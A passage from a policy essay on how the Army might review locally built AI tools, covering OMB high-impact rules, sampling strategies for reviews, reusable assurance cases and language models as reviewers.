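Civilian agencies already sort their AI by consequence. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the rules in its memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, jobs, health or safety. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including attacks that could seriously injure people. An official who disagrees about a particular tool has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official.

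Before an agency deploys a high-impact tool, it must test the tool, assess its effects and get comments from a reviewer who did not help develop it. Testers who can't look inside a vendor's model may instead question it and study the answers. Most Pentagon testers could do only this with Gemini. The agency must stop using a high-impact tool that doesn't comply unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

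The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons and command systems. A framework issued with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) set separate prohibited and high-impact categories for those systems. The White House rescinded the framework in June 2026 through NSPM-11 and ordered a replacement within 90 days that would follow the civilian rules as far as appropriate.

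The civilian record suggests that agencies sometimes understate consequences. Agencies outside the Pentagon and the intelligence community reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025. In 110 cases, they decided that a use in a category presumed to be high-impact was not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) put the number of high-impact uses at 445. Even if all 445 fell into the presumed categories, agencies exempted about one in five of the uses in those categories.

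Some of those exemptions were probably right. But Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies had argued the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. The builder of the strike-checking agent could make the same argument, since an officer approves every strike. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's rules, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which the strike-checking agent clearly is.

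Labels also changed around the April 2026 compliance deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which freed them from the requirements. The new labels could be correct, since an office assistant may well not be high-impact, but the timing is a good reason to have an outsider check them. The deadline did have some of its intended effect, as the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage.

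### Fifty reviews for a thousand tools

To compare the rules, suppose a corps has 1,000 locally built tools, ten of which could do serious harm, and its reviewers have time for 50 reviews.

If the reviewers take the 50 most-used tools and use is unrelated to consequence, they will reach

10 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.5

of the ten on average. There is about a 60 per cent chance that they will reach none. If dangerous tools were twice as likely as others to be popular, the average would still be only about one. It could easily be lower than 0.5, because small specialist staffs, such as those that plan artillery strikes, often do the most dangerous work.

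Drawing 50 names at random gives the same average of 0.5, but it has the advantage that a builder can't avoid review by keeping a tool's user numbers low.

Now suppose that the reviewers ask builders to declare which tools could do serious harm, and that three of the ten dangerous ones go undeclared. The reviewers reach the other seven at once and have 43 reviews left. If they draw these at random from the remaining 993 tools, the chance of finding at least one of the missing three is

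1 − (950 × 949 × 948) / (993 × 992 × 991) ≈ 12%.

They would need about 530 random reviews to raise that chance to 90 per cent, so a random audit is a poor way to find a few particular tools. It could still discourage builders from understating, but the penalty would have to be severe, because each of the three tools has only about a 4 per cent chance of being drawn.

Declarations still work far better than usage in this example, even with three wrong answers in ten. They work less well if builders are too cautious. If 100 people with harmless tools also declared them dangerous, reviewers could review fewer than half of the 107 declared tools. If they chose at random, they would review about three of the seven dangerous ones. Friedler's broader question would catch more dangerous tools, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

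### Signals that don't depend on the builder

A platform can check some declarations against its own records of which datasets a tool can read and what the tool is allowed to do. It could flag any tool that opens medical records, unit locations or lists of targets. An agent that only displays text is safer than one that can change a record or send a message, and a connection to a system that plans strikes or controls drones should trigger a review immediately. Joyce's registry would already include the data, so the Army would mainly have to add the permissions and connections.

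Suppose these signals flag 60 of the 993 tools that nobody declared, including two of the three dangerous ones. If the reviewers use their 43 spare reviews on the flagged tools, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two.

| How the corps chooses its 50 reviews | Dangerous tools reached, on average |
|---|---|
| Most used | 0.5 |
| At random | 0.5 |
| Declared dangerous, then at random | 7.1 |
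| Declared dangerous, then flagged by the platform | 8.4 |

The last row depends heavily on the quality of the signals, and they will miss some tools. On GenAI.mil, an officer can upload a list of protected sites as an ordinary file, so the platform would have to examine the file to identify it. A language model could do this and read the agent's instructions as well. Harmless data can also support a dangerous decision, as when a crew uses a weather agent to decide whether a medical helicopter can fly. It would be sensible to use about ten of the 43 spare reviews on randomly chosen tools, so that the reviewers occasionally find what the signals miss. With the other 33, they would still have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two flagged dangerous tools.

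The signals could also reduce paperwork. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" for agencies to list every use of off-the-shelf AI, but still requires a separate report on each high-impact use. The Army could likewise count its leave and uniform agents as a group and ask for details only about the tools that builders declare or the platform flags.

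### One argument for many similar tools

Hundreds of units may have an agent that answers questions from a regulation, so reviewers who review each tool from scratch repeat a lot of work. A reusable assurance case would spare them much of it. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Its author divides a main claim into smaller ones and supplies evidence for each.

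Engineers have used such cases for more than fifty years in safety-critical fields, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. The cases can be enormous. One for an air traffic control system may run to over 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. No sergeant will write anything like that for a leave agent, but a central team could write a short case for all leave agents and leave slots for each unit's own evidence. It might look like this:

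| Claim | What the central team writes once | What the unit adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the current rules | How to check the edition | The date of the uploaded file and the person who will replace it |
| Its answers are right | How often the shared model invents or misreads a rule | Thirty local questions with correct answers, and the agent's results |
| Mistakes do little harm | Forbidden uses, such as decisions about discipline | Who reads the answers and who can correct them |
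| It still works after an update | When to repeat the tests | Results from the latest model |

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose templates built on this principle in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The structure of the argument stays the same across systems, and each new user replaces the specific claims and evidence.

Checking only the slots could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose a full review takes an hour and a reviewer can check a unit's slots in ten minutes. In the example of 1,000 tools, the reviewers could give the seven declared tools a full review and use the other 43 hours to check the slots of 258 more. Even if they chose those at random, their chance of reaching at least one of the three undeclared tools would rise from 12 to 59 per cent. They would still have to recognise the danger in ten minutes, but they would be unlikely to miss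 a list of hospitals in the slot for a leave regulation.

Government policy is already moving toward grouping similar uses of AI. OMB tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. The legal site Lawfare reports that section 6603 of the same defence law requires the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. Reviewers should group tools by task, because two agents built on the same model can do very different work. Nichols compares a model's record on particular tasks to the task-based certification used in the military's readiness assessments.

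### A trial on government tenders

Lee and colleagues tried their method on a pilot system for judging companies' bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, and in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers aimed to show that a person and the AI were no worse than two people. Across 200 synthetic bids, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time and pairs of one person and the AI 2.8 per cent. The limit was 5 per cent, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

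That conclusion is too strong. If the percentages count bids, each stands for about six disagreements, and the true rate could be above 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Agreement is also a weak substitute for accuracy, since a person and an AI that both favour well-written bids will agree even when those bids are poor value for money. The trial does show how a structured case helps a reader find the weak step, because the case sets out the claim, the limit and the evidence separately.

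The template for updates needs a similar correction. It requires evidence that a changed system shows no statistically significant decline from the previous version, and a small test can easily provide that. Suppose an update broke three of a leave agent's 30 answers and fixed none. The decline would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, because if breaks and fixes were equally likely, three changed answers would all be breaks one time in eight. A unit could therefore make its agent more likely to pass by asking fewer questions. The template should name the largest acceptable decline and require a test big enough to rule out anything worse. The researchers' template for comparing an AI with people already works like this.

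### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review assurance cases. They had four models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, then rated the reviews on a scale where lower is better. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when given an example and step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o without that help did worst, at 3.59.

The models were generally best at checking form. For example, they usually found at least half of the duplicate labels in a case. They were weaker when the argument relied on outside documents, and all of them sometimes invented problems or details. In the safety case for an infusion pump, two elements had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both as lacking supporting evidence, although one had it. The researchers concluded that people still have to correct the reviews. All four models are old, and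 current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but even a better model can't assess a document it hasn't been given.

This suggests that the Army could use a model to find empty slots, old dates and missing test results before a person looks at the case. The reviewer could then spend the ten minutes judging whether the 30 questions resemble the ones soldiers ask.

Language models can also write assurance cases. The title of *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes an industrial use, for compliance with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Lee and colleagues consider models useful for first drafts but found in earlier studies that, without human review, models struggle to be accurate and to provide traceable evidence. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that reviewers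 may struggle to tell a model's case from a person's. A builder could ask the agent's own model to fill in the template, including the test results, and submit a convincing account of tests that never happened.

### The objection that templates become box-ticking

Critics could reasonably argue that a template makes this worse, because it shows builders what a good answer looks like. Reviewers can fall into the same habit. Yu and colleagues note that they may concentrate on a case's presentation when the case is so long that its argument is hard to find. With ten minutes per tool, they would be tempted to do that even when the case is short.

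One remedy is to build objections, which safety engineers call defeaters, into the template. A rebuttal is a counter-argument with its own support, such as an example of the agent giving a wrong answer about parental leave. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence, for example by showing that the builder wrote the agent's instructions with the 30 test questions in view. The unit has to answer each defeater with evidence before the case can pass. Models can help generate defeaters. For a self-driving system, DeepSeek-R1 generated the objection that the same test logs supported one claim about design and another about operation, and might not fully cover both.

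Reviewers should also repeat some of the tests. If a unit reports 30 correct answers but six are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. Repeating tests takes longer than looking for blank spaces, so reviewers might do it for one case in five, without announcing which.

Defeaters can become a box-ticking exercise too, once every unit has copied the same stock reply. The central team would have to keep adding new ones based on real failures. If a battalion's leave agent gave a wrong answer because it ignored a footnote, the team could add that failure to the template. Every unit with a leave agent would then have to test its agent on a question that depends on a footnote.
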